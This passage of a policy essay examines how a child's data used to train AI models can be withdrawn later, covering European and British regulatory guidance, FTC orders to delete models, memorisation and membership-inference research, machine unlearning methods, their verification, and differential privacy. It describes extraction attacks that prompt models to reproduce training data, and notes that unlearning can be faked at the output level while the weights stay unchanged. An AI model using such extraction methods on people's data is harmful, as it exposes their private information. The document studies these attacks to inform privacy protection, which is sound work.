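These rulings help answer the factual question of whether training material can survive in a model's weights. They don't settle the privacy question, because a model could reveal a child's illness without reproducing any sentence about her.

### Asking a company to act on its model

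The CNIL's current advice is fairly lenient towards developers. Under it, a company that receives Lena's letter should tell her whether it is treating the letter as a request about the training data, the model or both. If the company still has the training data, it should search it for her data, then test whether the model has memorised what it finds. If it no longer has the training data, it can ask her for the prompts that she thinks make the model output her data.

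If the company finds something, what it must do depends on the risk to her and the cost to the company. In one CNIL example, a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model can in principle expect a refusal, because retraining costs too much. In another, an insurer's model reveals the details of a customer's settlement, and the company should in principle find a solution. A child's recordings seem closer to the second example.

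The CNIL considers retraining the most effective solution and lets companies handle requests in batches. A company normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the work is complex. If retraining would take longer or cost too much, the company can filter the model's outputs instead. The CNIL prefers filters that catch personal information in general to a blacklist of people who have objected, because a blacklist can help someone work out who is on it.

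Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more sceptical about filters. Its 2024 consultation response, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, says that filters may not be enough because they leave the data in the model. If a model contains personal data, the ICO expects developers to have a way of handling requests about the model as well as the training data, and warns that without one their processing may be unlawful. Developers had given it no clear, verifiable evidence of measures that work.

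The ICO's general guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, is more cautious. A company that erases someone's training data doesn't have to erase every model built with that data, unless a model contains the data or lets someone infer it. In that case the company may have to retrain or delete the model. The guidance adds that a company may be unable to tell whether a request has any basis unless the person presents evidence. The ICO (2026) is working on a code of practice for AI, which the law has required since 12 May. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected the code before the end of the year.

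Proxies are poorly placed to provide evidence that a model has retained someone's data. A mother would have to guess which prompts might make the model reproduce something her four-year-old once said, and a model that only transcribes speech takes no prompts. The company is much better placed to test the model, but only if it can still identify the child in its data, and it may have removed names for good privacy reasons.

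Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that the GDPR's rights to withdraw consent and to have data deleted are very likely not respected in AI development. That seems right about finished models but too sweeping about the data files, which companies can delete if they have kept track of them.

### Orders to delete a model

Someone who can show that a company never had valid permission may get a stronger remedy than someone who withdraws it. If the notice to Lena's mother had mentioned only "improving our service", Lena could argue that her mother never agreed to training, which would make the training itself unlawful. According to the EDPB's opinion, a regulator that finds a company used data unlawfully may order the company to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model, if that is proportionate.

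The boy whose home video a company copied without asking would be in a similar position if the company's claim of legitimate interests failed. In one example from the EDPB's (2026) draft guidelines on web scraping, an organisation that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no precautions can't rely on legitimate interests. Under the guidelines, the difficulty of deleting personal data from a trained model is also a consequence that weighs against the company.

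European regulators have the power to act, but their enforcement record against generative AI companies is limited. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled Italy's 15 million euro fine on OpenAI. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, which begins "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", suggests that this was the only such fine.

In the United States, the FTC has obtained several orders that reach models:

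| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the order covered |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept pictures after people closed their accounts | The pictures of people who had closed accounts, face data taken without express consent, and face recognition models or algorithms built with users' pictures |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without proper notice and parental consent | The data wrongly collected from children under 13, and any algorithms derived from them |
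| Edmodo, 2023 | Its school platform collected pupils' data without valid consent and used them for advertising | Models or algorithms built with children's data that it had collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation |
| Amazon, over Alexa, 2023 | It kept children's voice recordings indefinitely, and kept transcripts after parents had asked for deletion | Inactive child accounts, plus a ban on using voice and location data that people had asked it to delete to create or improve products such as models |
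| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its shops' face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl | The images, and algorithms developed from them, including those held by other companies |

The Alexa case is closest to Lena's, because the parents had let Amazon record their children and later asked it to delete the data, but it had the least effect on the models. Amazon paid 25 million dollars and kept the speech models it had already trained, while WW and Kurbo paid 1.5 million and had to destroy their algorithms. One likely reason is that a diet app can do without an algorithm much more easily than millions of households can do without a working speaker. So the remedy of destroying models may be weakest against the largest ones, which also contain the most people's data.

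The FTC has used the remedy since then, including in 2024 against Avast, a security software company that had sold its customers' browsing histories. These cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how a court would rule if a company contested the remedy. They also don't establish how much of a child's data a model must be trained on before it has to be deleted. An order covering any model built even partly on the data would be simple to apply to Kurbo, but it could force a company to delete a general speech model because of one recording in ten million. Outsiders rarely learn whether a company obeyed, since it reports its compliance to the agency.

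### Lena's letter in 2038

The date of a refusal matters more than how firmly anyone words it.

| When the refusal arrives | Who can send it | What it can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026, before training | Her mother | The recordings, transcripts and known copies, so the model never uses them |
| Early 2027, during training | Her mother | The same, and the model too if the company goes back to an early checkpoint |
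| 2030, when Lena is eight | Her mother | The files and the company's own model, but not the copies people have downloaded |
| 2038, when Lena is 16 | Lena | Any files still left, the company's old model and the descendants somebody can trace |

By 2038 the company should have deleted the recordings, because the GDPR doesn't allow it to keep them for longer than it needs them. It may truthfully reply that it has no file on her. The 2027 model will be 11 years old and few people will still want it, so the company could delete its own copy at almost no cost, but by then the deletion may make little difference. Newer models that the company trained on the same data, or on the old model's output, will be worth much more to it, and it will resist changing them.

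Lena's legal position may also improve with time. In 2027 the company might have shown that nobody could realistically extract a child's speech from the weights, which would have put the weights outside the GDPR. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, warns that identifying people tends to get easier as techniques improve. If the chance of identifying someone is no longer insignificant, data that were anonymous count as personal again, and the organisation becomes answerable for using them. The CNIL likewise tells companies that they may one day have to meet requests they can refuse today. That would help Lena if the company is still trading and still holds the model.

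Anyone who had kept a copy of the weights could use the same techniques. Under the draft guidelines, data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, so each holder's duties depend on what that holder could do with the file. Lena would have to write to each holder separately. The French search tool, if it still exists, could give her the names of some developers who published models made from those weights. She has no way of finding the other holders.

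## How machine unlearning works and how well it removes data

If Lena's letter arrives while the company still runs its 2027 model, the company could retrain the model without her recordings, but few companies would do that for one teenager. Researchers have therefore worked for about a decade on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Some methods come with a mathematical proof, but most of those that work on large models have only test results, which are mixed.

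### The model that would have existed without her

There is no single model that the company would have had if Lena had never used the app. Training software starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines success in terms of probabilities. Unlearning is exact if every possible model is as likely to result from training with Lena's recordings and then unlearning them as from training without them. Retraining from scratch without the recordings meets this definition automatically.

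Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the two processes, and its formal version measures the gap with two numbers, ε and δ. Write A(D) for the model that comes from training on all the data D, x for Lena's recordings, and U for the unlearning method. For every set T of possible models, the method must satisfy

P[U(A(D), x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without x) ∈ T] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. When both numbers are 0, this is exact unlearning. When ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier than it would have been without her, apart from the leftover δ, which should be tiny. When ε is 5 the factor is 148, which promises very little.

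The inequality looks like the one for differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on the model from the start of training. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept differential privacy as unlearning, because records can still influence the model, and a model that its training data couldn't influence at all wouldn't learn anything.

Methods with a proven ε mostly suit simple models, such as linear regression. Researchers developed nearly all of them for models that sort things into categories, not for models that generate text or images (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Engineers who say they have "unlearned" something from a large language model usually mean that they adjusted the weights and then ran some tests. In its reply to Lena, a company could use the word for this or for a method with a proven ε.

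### What a model keeps

How much there is to remove depends on how much of her recordings the model has memorised. The most direct test is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce its training data. A tester typically gives the model the first 50 tokens (fragments of words) of a passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the next 50.

Language models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from its training data. The version with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6 per cent of them exactly, and one with 160 million weights completed 2.7 per cent. Commercial systems also reproduce training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*,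 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got three of the four chatbots they tested to reproduce over 70 per cent of one famous novel, though most of their attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't always mean memorisation, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data, to continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens. It was right for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data and 1.8 per cent of passages too recent to be in it, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was probably guesswork. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, which made a match much stronger evidence of memorisation.

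They also distinguished what a model has memorised from what anyone could extract from it. For each stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, they calculated the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would produce it, and compared the result with a later novel by the same author that the model couldn't have trained on. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book, but only 12.3 per cent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest was so improbable that producing it at a thousand attempts a second would take longer than the age of the universe. The same model showed almost no detectable memorisation of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*.

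Failing to extract something from a model doesn't show that it is gone. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the same point, and cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences and are more likely to memorise repeated ones. Lena's chats with a story app exist in one place, so they are probably at less risk of being memorised than famous novels, which are repeated all over the internet.

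### Was she in the data at all?

A membership test only tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. A model usually assigns a slightly higher probability to text it has trained on. The tester measures that probability, and stronger tests compare it with the probability from reference models trained without the text. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

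Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to properly evaluate one of the best tests of whether a record was in a model's training data. Under normal training conditions, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7. The result for a single record could change if the software processed the data in a different order. Of the 1,000 records that the test marked most confidently as training data, 713 really were. The researchers couldn't realistically extract any of the 713 from the model, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

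Newer tests haven't done much better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of them on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights, using similar records from inside and outside the training set, and the best average AUC was 0.68. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the power of the leading test, which is better at ranking records than at determining whether a particular record was in the training set.

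The cleanest evidence on whether a test can detect a record that a model trained on only once comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated one stage of the official training of a small OLMo 2 model, inserting one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. Their reference was the official run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. A real tester would not have such a close reference. For new documents inserted once, the test's AUC was 0.767, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that flagged only 1 per cent of the held-out documents, it caught 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source caught up to 31.4 per cent.

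If a regulator ran the basic version on 1,000 children, ten of whom had recordings in the training set, it would expect to wrongly flag about ten of the other 990 and probably flag none of the ten whose recordings were used. All these experiments used text, and speech models may behave differently, but the test would need to be far more accurate to support an accusation based on one child's recording.

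### A faint trace in no particular place

Banaei and colleagues also found why a single record is so hard to isolate. Among the scientific papers in their experiment, inserting a paper raised the model's probability for each of its tokens by about 2 per cent, compared with its held-out partner. But papers they never inserted also became more probable, by about 4 per cent per token, because similar papers had been inserted. If speech models are similar, other four-year-olds' recordings may raise the probability of Lena's sentences more than her own recordings do. Like any training data, her recordings changed all the weights a little, in much the same direction as everybody else's.

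Staufer (2025) argues in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a company has to find out which facts about a person a model holds before it can remove any of them. This is difficult because models tend to blend people who seldom appear in the training data with others like them, and may invent details. If Lena asks a chatbot where she went to nursery school and it names a plausible one, it might have memorised the answer, inferred it from her surname and town, or guessed.

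Obscurity doesn't fully protect a record. Hayes and colleagues found that the records easiest to detect tended to be longer and to contain rarer words, as a medical file about a rare disease might. Repetition matters even more. In the coin-flip experiment, the test caught most documents once they had appeared between four and eight times. Testing a whole collection was easier still, and 13 matched pairs gave the researchers an 80 per cent chance of showing that the model had trained on it.

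The family of a vlogger's daughter could therefore probably show that a model was trained on her videos, if they got the access they needed. The family of a toddler who appears in one clip could hardly ever show this, although the model is also much less likely to contain a likeness of the toddler that someone could extract.

The traces partly fade as training continues. Documents inserted early in that training stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of it. The later training that turned the raw model into an assistant removed less, leaving 89 per cent of the average effect.

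### Splitting the data in advance

A company can make exact unlearning cheaper if it prepares for refusals before it trains. The best-known scheme is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. It works like this:

1. The company divides the data at random into shards, with each recording in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between them.
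3. Within a shard it adds the data in slices, and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. When somebody uses the system, all the models answer and the majority wins.
5. When Lena refuses, the company finds her shard, deletes her recordings, goes back to the weights it saved before her slice, and retrains that one model from there.

The other models never trained on her data, so the company does not need to retrain them. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight refusals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 refusals from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder photograph collection with 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by about 19 percentage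 points, because each small model had too few examples of each category. Starting every shard from a model already trained on public images recovered most of the loss in a similar test, but people whose data is in the public images cannot then withdraw it.

The savings also depend on how many people refuse at once. If there are S shards and the refusals fall at random, one refusal misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. K refusals all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of shards that the company has to retrain is therefore

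1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

If refusals are spread at random across 20 shards, one refusal means retraining 5 per cent of the shards, 20 refusals mean retraining 64 per cent on average, and 60 mean retraining 95 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once refusals outnumber shards by about three to one. They thought this would rarely happen, because figures from Google suggested that deletion requests would cover about one record in a million.

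Children who grow up don't refuse at that rate, because a whole year group is asked in the same year. A hospital group that trained a model on scans of 120,000 babies, 6,000 born in each of 20 years, might write to each of them at 16. If one in a hundred refused, the 60 refusals each year would require 95 per cent of the work of full retraining. If they refused as often as the lung cancer patients who answered their letters (11 per cent), the 660 refusals would affect every shard. To keep the work down to 10 per cent, the hospital group would need about 6,300 shards of 19 babies each, and 19 babies are too few to train a useful model.

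But the hospital knows when the refusals will come. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping people who are likely to refuse, which here means one shard for each year of birth. Each year's 660 refusals then fall in the same shard, and the hospital retrains one model in 20. They warn that this kind of grouping can make a model's predictions less fair, since people who are likely to refuse may have other things in common. Grouping by birth year seems fairly unlikely to cause this problem, unless the hospital changed its scanners. The method would work less well if silence counted as refusal. If only 21 per cent said yes, as in the proton radiotherapy registry, the shard would shrink from 6,000 babies to 1,260.

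*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds only if people's deletion requests don't depend on the published model. Parents break this condition if they request deletion because a chatbot repeated something about their son, since the list of people removed then contains information about the old model. The paper gives a modified scheme that draws shards independently of one another and keeps a guarantee in such cases.

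Sharding can help Lena only if the story company used it in 2026, since Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert a finished model to it. Sharding also suits a model that votes on whether a scan looks abnormal much better than a large model that generates speech, which needs as much data as possible in one place.

### Changing a finished model

For a model that already exists, the simplest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error L. To unlearn Lena's recordings, engineers measure the error on those recordings only and move each weight the other way:

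new w = old w + η × (∂L/∂w)

The error can keep rising without limit. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) explains that a run that goes too far can wipe out related abilities and leave a model that produces gibberish. Engineers usually limit the damage by alternating the steps that raise the error with ordinary training on data they want to keep.

Preference-style methods borrow a technique that developers use to make chatbots polite. The software takes two answers to a question, perhaps the original one and "I don't know", and adjusts the model's weights to make the second more probable. Negative preference optimisation uses only the unwanted answer, and makes smaller adjustments as that answer becomes less likely. In its simplest form, the software multiplies each backward step by 2r/(1 + r), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The multiplier starts at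 1 and falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely, so the adjustments almost stop before they ruin the model.

Other methods alter the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers look for the patterns that appear when the model processes the unwanted topic, then weaken or scramble them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) objects that this assumes the information sits in a few identifiable places. It conjectures that existing methods change the outputs while the internal numbers still carry the information.

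An output filter, the crudest option, removes nothing from the model's weights. It can even require the company to keep data it is supposed to delete, because the filter needs a record of Lena's surname to block it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes suppressing behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting that would withstand somebody with full access to the weights. It classes most methods that adjust weights against chosen data as suppression, and regards true forgetting as an open problem for large language models.

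### What happens when researchers test them

TOFU, an early benchmark from 2024, trains a model on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, applies an unlearning method to make it forget some of them, and compares the result with a model that never trained on those authors. Because the authors don't exist, the comparison model can't have learnt about them elsewhere. MUSE, also from 2024, uses news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. It checks whether the model still repeats the text and whether it reveals which texts it was trained on. Most of the methods first tested on MUSE reduced quoting to some degree, but only one avoided serious leaks about what was in the training data, and many made the model worse at other things.

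That pattern persisted in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), which had a model with 7 billion weights unlearn three subjects. After preference-style training, the model reproduced almost nothing, but a membership test scored between 0.998 and 1, up from 0.92 to 0.99 before the unlearning. The company would have stopped the model from quoting the data without hiding that the data had been there. A membership test on Lena's recordings might have found nothing before the unlearning, and a clumsy attempt to remove them could make them stand out. A model that assigns her sentences abnormally low probabilities also reveals that it was trained on them, which is why benchmarks such as MUSE penalise a model for treating the removed data as either too familiar or too unfamiliar.

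Removed material can also come back when companies compress a model, which they often do by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper machines or phones. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Unlearning tends to change weights by small amounts, and rounding can undo those changes. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that compression weakens the forgetting more than it weakens the model's general ability. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that 4-bit rounding generally brings back more removed material than 8-bit rounding does.

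Newer methods resist this better, though unevenly. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for word-for-word repetition of news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of their content from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for books.

Further training, which companies do all the time to keep their models up to date, is the other common way for removed material to return. When it does, it is hard to tell whether the model had kept the material or simply learned it quickly. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, gives the unlearned model and a model that never had the data the same short course of training on the removed material. If the unlearned model then answers 70 per cent of the questions and the other model answers 20 per cent, the unlearned model had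 not really forgotten the material.

The best recent result is encouraging. *RepSelect* (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model with 8 billion weights. Compression and further training on harmless documents raised the probability of the removed answers by no more than 0.1 points. Further training on material similar to what the researchers had removed was a harder test, and a speech company is likely to do the equivalent, because it will keep training on other children's data.

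The tools for measuring forgetting can also be unreliable. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied 20 measures of forgetting to 150 unlearned models, then compressed the models or trained them a little more. Several popular measures, including one that counts overlapping text, gave worse scores for many models after compression. A company that tested its model only before compressing it might sincerely but wrongly tell Lena that her data were gone.

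Unlearning can also harm people who didn't ask for it. If engineers make a speech model unlearn one young girl's recordings, it may get worse at understanding other young children, because their voices are the closest to hers. Nobody is likely to notice unless the company tests the model's accuracy on children separately.

### A record, a fact, a likeness and a skill

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than 30 computer scientists and lawyers, argue that no machine unlearning method will deliver what law and policy expect of it. Their argument rests on the difference between removing data from a model's training and suppressing content in its output. Doing one doesn't accomplish the other, though lawmakers tend to assume it does. People also mean different things when they ask a company to remove them from a model.

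| What she wants gone | Retraining without her files | Suppressing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Her recordings | Works if the company finds every copy | Leaves their effect in the weights |
| A fact about her | Can fail, because other people's files may contain it | Makes it less likely to appear |
| Her likeness | Can fail, because she appears in other people's files | Makes it less likely to appear |
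| Her part in the model's general skill | Works, though other children's data supply nearly the same skill | Leaves it |

​

The first row is harder than it looks because someone has to decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove a person's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures where she is walking past in the background. A brother who appears in the family pictures may be happy for them to be kept.

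Facts are harder to remove, because a model can infer them from other data. Suppose a company retrains a model without any of one man's data. If a user then tells the model the man's age, job and town, it may still suggest the right diagnosis for his illness, having learnt from similar people who agreed to the use of their data. Bogen and colleagues give an example of the same problem with likeness. The developers of one image generator used only openly licensed pictures, but it could still draw Mickey Mouse because people had shared their holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, removing a vlogger's videos of their daughter may not remove her likeness from a model if her cousins and school also post pictures of her.

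They concluded that regulators should ask for reasonable best efforts and shouldn't impose massive fines when a model still produces something similar. They also doubted that the technical methods would improve much soon. Two years later, that looks a little too pessimistic, since some methods now pass tests that earlier ones failed. But better suppression doesn't answer the main argument, because a model may still contain a fact it never produces, and may produce one it never trained on.

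The more important reply, which Bogen and colleagues partly make themselves, is that some refusals don't need all of this. If the complaint is that nobody validly consented to the use of certain data, removing those data may be enough, even if the model can still draw inferences from other people's. Most cases in which a proxy decided are of this kind. Lena's complaint is that her mother allowed a company to use her recordings. Filtering the model's output wouldn't answer that complaint at all, but retraining the model without her recordings would answer it completely, even if the new model recognised four-year-olds just as well and its output were indistinguishable from the old one's.

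Other refusals are meant to keep something private. If Ruth's son Daniel withdraws her recordings because she said what she thinks of her daughter-in-law, he wants to stop the remark from coming out, and he may not care whether her pauses and pitch helped the model to detect dementia. A good filter on the model's output might satisfy him, but retraining the model without her recordings might not if someone else's text in the training data includes the remark. A company that receives a withdrawal should therefore find out what the person objects to before it picks a method, but withdrawal forms seldom include this question.

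### Why outsiders can't easily check

Suppose the company replies to Lena that it has unlearned her recordings. She could first use the service to see whether it outputs anything of hers, which *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, calls behavioural verification. Finding nothing would be weak evidence of unlearning, because the service probably wouldn't have output anything of hers before either. Even with the near-perfect reference model in the coin-flip experiment, the basic membership test missed 96 per cent of the documents that were in the data. If such a test doesn't detect Lena's recordings after the unlearning, it very likely wouldn't have detected them before.

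*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that a company can make a model's outputs look as if it has unlearned the data while leaving its weights unchanged. Tests that check only the outputs assume that this hasn't happened. The paper concludes that no verification method is yet both accurate and widely usable.

Inspecting a model's weights, if the company allows it, can't prove that the company left particular data out of training. Bourtoule and colleagues note that two training runs on the same data can give different weights, and that runs on different data can, in principle, give the same ones. In their view, the evidence has to come from a training method that guarantees removal if the company carries it out correctly.

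Families might do better by testing together. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect a collection in the coin-flip experiment, but each pair needs one document that was in the data and a similar one that wasn't, and the test needs a reference model. The number rose only to 14 when the reference was a second official run that took the same data in a different order. It rose to 87 when the reference was the publicly available version from before that stage of training, which is closer to what outsiders could get. The testers also need the exact probabilities the model assigns, which many commercial services don't provide. Eighty-seven families whose children used the same story app could perhaps find one another through a consumer group. Finding 87 similar recordings that the company never had would be harder, and the families would need to run the test before the unlearning as well as after.

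Another approach, described in *SMS* (2025), is to seed the model in advance so that a check can detect a person's data before unlearning and should no longer detect it afterwards. This would give Lena a clearer answer than a test on ordinary recordings, but someone would have had to arrange it before the model was finished, when she was four.

The remaining option is to send in an auditor. An auditor with access could check the list of files used in the retraining against Lena's account number and watch part of the run. This would be much better evidence than a chatbot's answers. But the auditor would also have to be sure that the model on the company's servers next month is the one that came out of that run.

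## Steps before training that keep a later refusal effective

An auditor has much less to check if the company prepared for refusals before it trained anything. Some preparations apply more widely than sharded training, and they differ considerably in how much they leave for Lena to decide at 16.

### Waiting until the person can decide

If a hospital stores a baby's scans and trains on them only after asking him at 16, it has nothing to remove from any model if he refuses. In 2009, biobank researchers debated a proposal for a similar delay. General-population biobanks would keep storing and analysing children's DNA with their parents' permission, but would not share individual samples or sequences with outsiders until the donors had agreed as adults. Disease-specific biobanks would have been exempt. *Ethical aspects of human biobanks* reports that opponents expected a serious delay to research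 on children, which might leave a whole generation behind.

One critic quoted by BioEd Online saw little point in trying to stop genetic data from spreading, and wanted stronger laws against using them to people's disadvantage. Another researcher said that long-term studies can't use data on people they have lost touch with anyway. If so, such studies lose little when donors don't reply. AI training is different, because an infant's brain scan with a diagnosis is useful for training even if nobody hears from the child again.

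The delay is longest for the youngest children. Suppose a hospital starts storing scans of children of all ages in 2027 and asks each child at 16 whether it may use them. By 2031 it will have asked everyone who was 12 or older in 2027, but it has to wait until 2043 to ask those who were newborns. A model trained in the meantime would have the least data from the youngest patients.

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) found that children made up under 1 per cent of patients in 117 public datasets that gave enough information about age, but accounted for 4 per cent of scans in seven American health systems. The researchers also trained models on adults' chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart and tested them on healthy children. The younger the child, the more often the models raised a false alarm, because children's hearts are naturally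 larger relative to their chests. The children's data were not missing because of an embargo, but an embargo on sharing such data would widen the gap.

Waiting until people can decide for themselves would permanently exclude someone with advanced dementia. It also requires someone to keep the files secure for years. That is reasonable for a hospital that needs a child's records anyway, but a story app has no such reason to keep recordings of a four-year-old's voice until she is 16, and it would do better to delete them.

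### Consent records and the next training run

Companies replace their models often, so a refusal can take effect at the next replacement if the company knows whose data to leave out. For each recording, it needs to store who gave permission and in what role, which uses the permission covered, when the permission ends, and which models have trained on the recording. These records go a little further than the tags Javed and colleagues proposed for data from emergencies. Before a training run, software can then remove every recording whose permission has expired or been refused. The company has to keep a key that links recordings to people, preferably somewhere its engineers can't browse.

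Retirement dates give a rough idea of the wait. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, retired models went out of service about 12 to 25 months after the date in their names. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after 16 months, and GPT-4o mini after 30. If a training set closes g months before the model's release and the model then serves for L months, a refusal that just misses the closing date has to wait

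g + L months

until the last affected model goes out of service. Neither list shows when training sets closed, so g has to be a guess. If it is six months, and the company closes one new set a year, the unluckiest refusal waits 18 to 31 months at Anthropic's rate of retirement. The average one waits 12 to 25.

That estimate may be optimistic. New versions come quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks apart, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifespans. But a new version may be the old model with some further training. If the company starts from the old weights or trains on the old model's output, leaving Lena's files out of the new data achieves little.

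Retiring a model doesn't delete it. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers can still use it through the company's programming interface until January 2027. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats a commitment to preserve the weights of retired models, and the company hopes to make old models available again one day. It has decent reasons, including research and the possible welfare of the models. A company that preserves a model trained on children's data should exclude it from any revival, or at least ask for consent again first.

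An end date is the most useful entry in the consent record. If Lena's mother agrees only until Lena turns 16, the recordings are removed from the dataset on that birthday unless Lena renews the permission, so her silence counts as a refusal. *Paediatric biobanking for health* favours "dynamic consent", in which people can adjust their choices as new risks appear, and a parent could use the same system until the child takes over the decision. For the boy whose clip a crawler copied, there is no consent to record. But if the company had stored the address of the page it took the clip from, his mother could at least ask for the clip to be removed before the next training run.

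### Looking things up instead of training

Some systems don't need to learn from a person's data. In retrieval, a company keeps documents in a searchable store. When somebody asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from both.

This could work well for Ruth's care home. Its staff want to know whether she takes sugar and what her late husband did for a living, and the answers are in her recorded chats. If the home puts the transcripts in a store, her son Daniel can have them deleted in the afternoon, and answers given that evening won't draw on them.

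Backups may still hold the transcripts for months. The search index usually contains a list of numbers computed from each passage, which somebody has to delete separately. Logs may contain earlier answers that quoted her, and if the home's supplier trains its next model on those logs, her words will be used in training after all. A refusal therefore has to cover the logs, and the contract should forbid training on them.

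Retrieval can also expose more than training would, since it may show staff Ruth's exact words about her daughter-in-law. It also sends each passage it finds to whoever operates the model. Under the US National Institutes of Health's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers who type controlled human genomic data into a public AI tool breach the ban on passing on such data.

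Retrieval does little for the university that wants to use Ruth's voice to detect dementia. It supplies facts, but a model has to be trained to learn what hesitant speech sounds like or how four-year-olds pronounce "th".

### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy uses the same kind of inequality as approximate unlearning, but it compares two training runs. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

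P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

To stay within this limit, the software calculates how each record would change the model's weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds enough random noise to hide whether any single change of up to that size was included.

The limit applies to the weights themselves. It therefore holds even against someone who has the whole model on their own computer, where an output filter would be useless (*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, 2026).

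### One photograph or one child

The protection that differential privacy gives depends on what counts as a record. Suppose a company trains on family photographs with ε = 0.1, counting each photograph as a record. If a toddler appears in one of them, including that photograph can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, about 1.105, apart from δ. An outcome with a 0.5 per cent chance without the photograph has at most about a 0.55 per cent chance with it.

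Now take a girl who appears in 50. The standard rule multiplies ε by the number of records, so her bound is

50 × 0.1 = 5, and e^5 ≈ 148

The same 0.5 per cent chance could now be as high as 74 per cent. The rule also multiplies δ, by about 1,400 in this case. These figures are upper limits. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses tighter bounds that exist for the usual training method. The company still can't promise her anything close to what it promises the toddler. For a vlogger's daughter, who may appear in thousands of images, the formula gives no guarantee.

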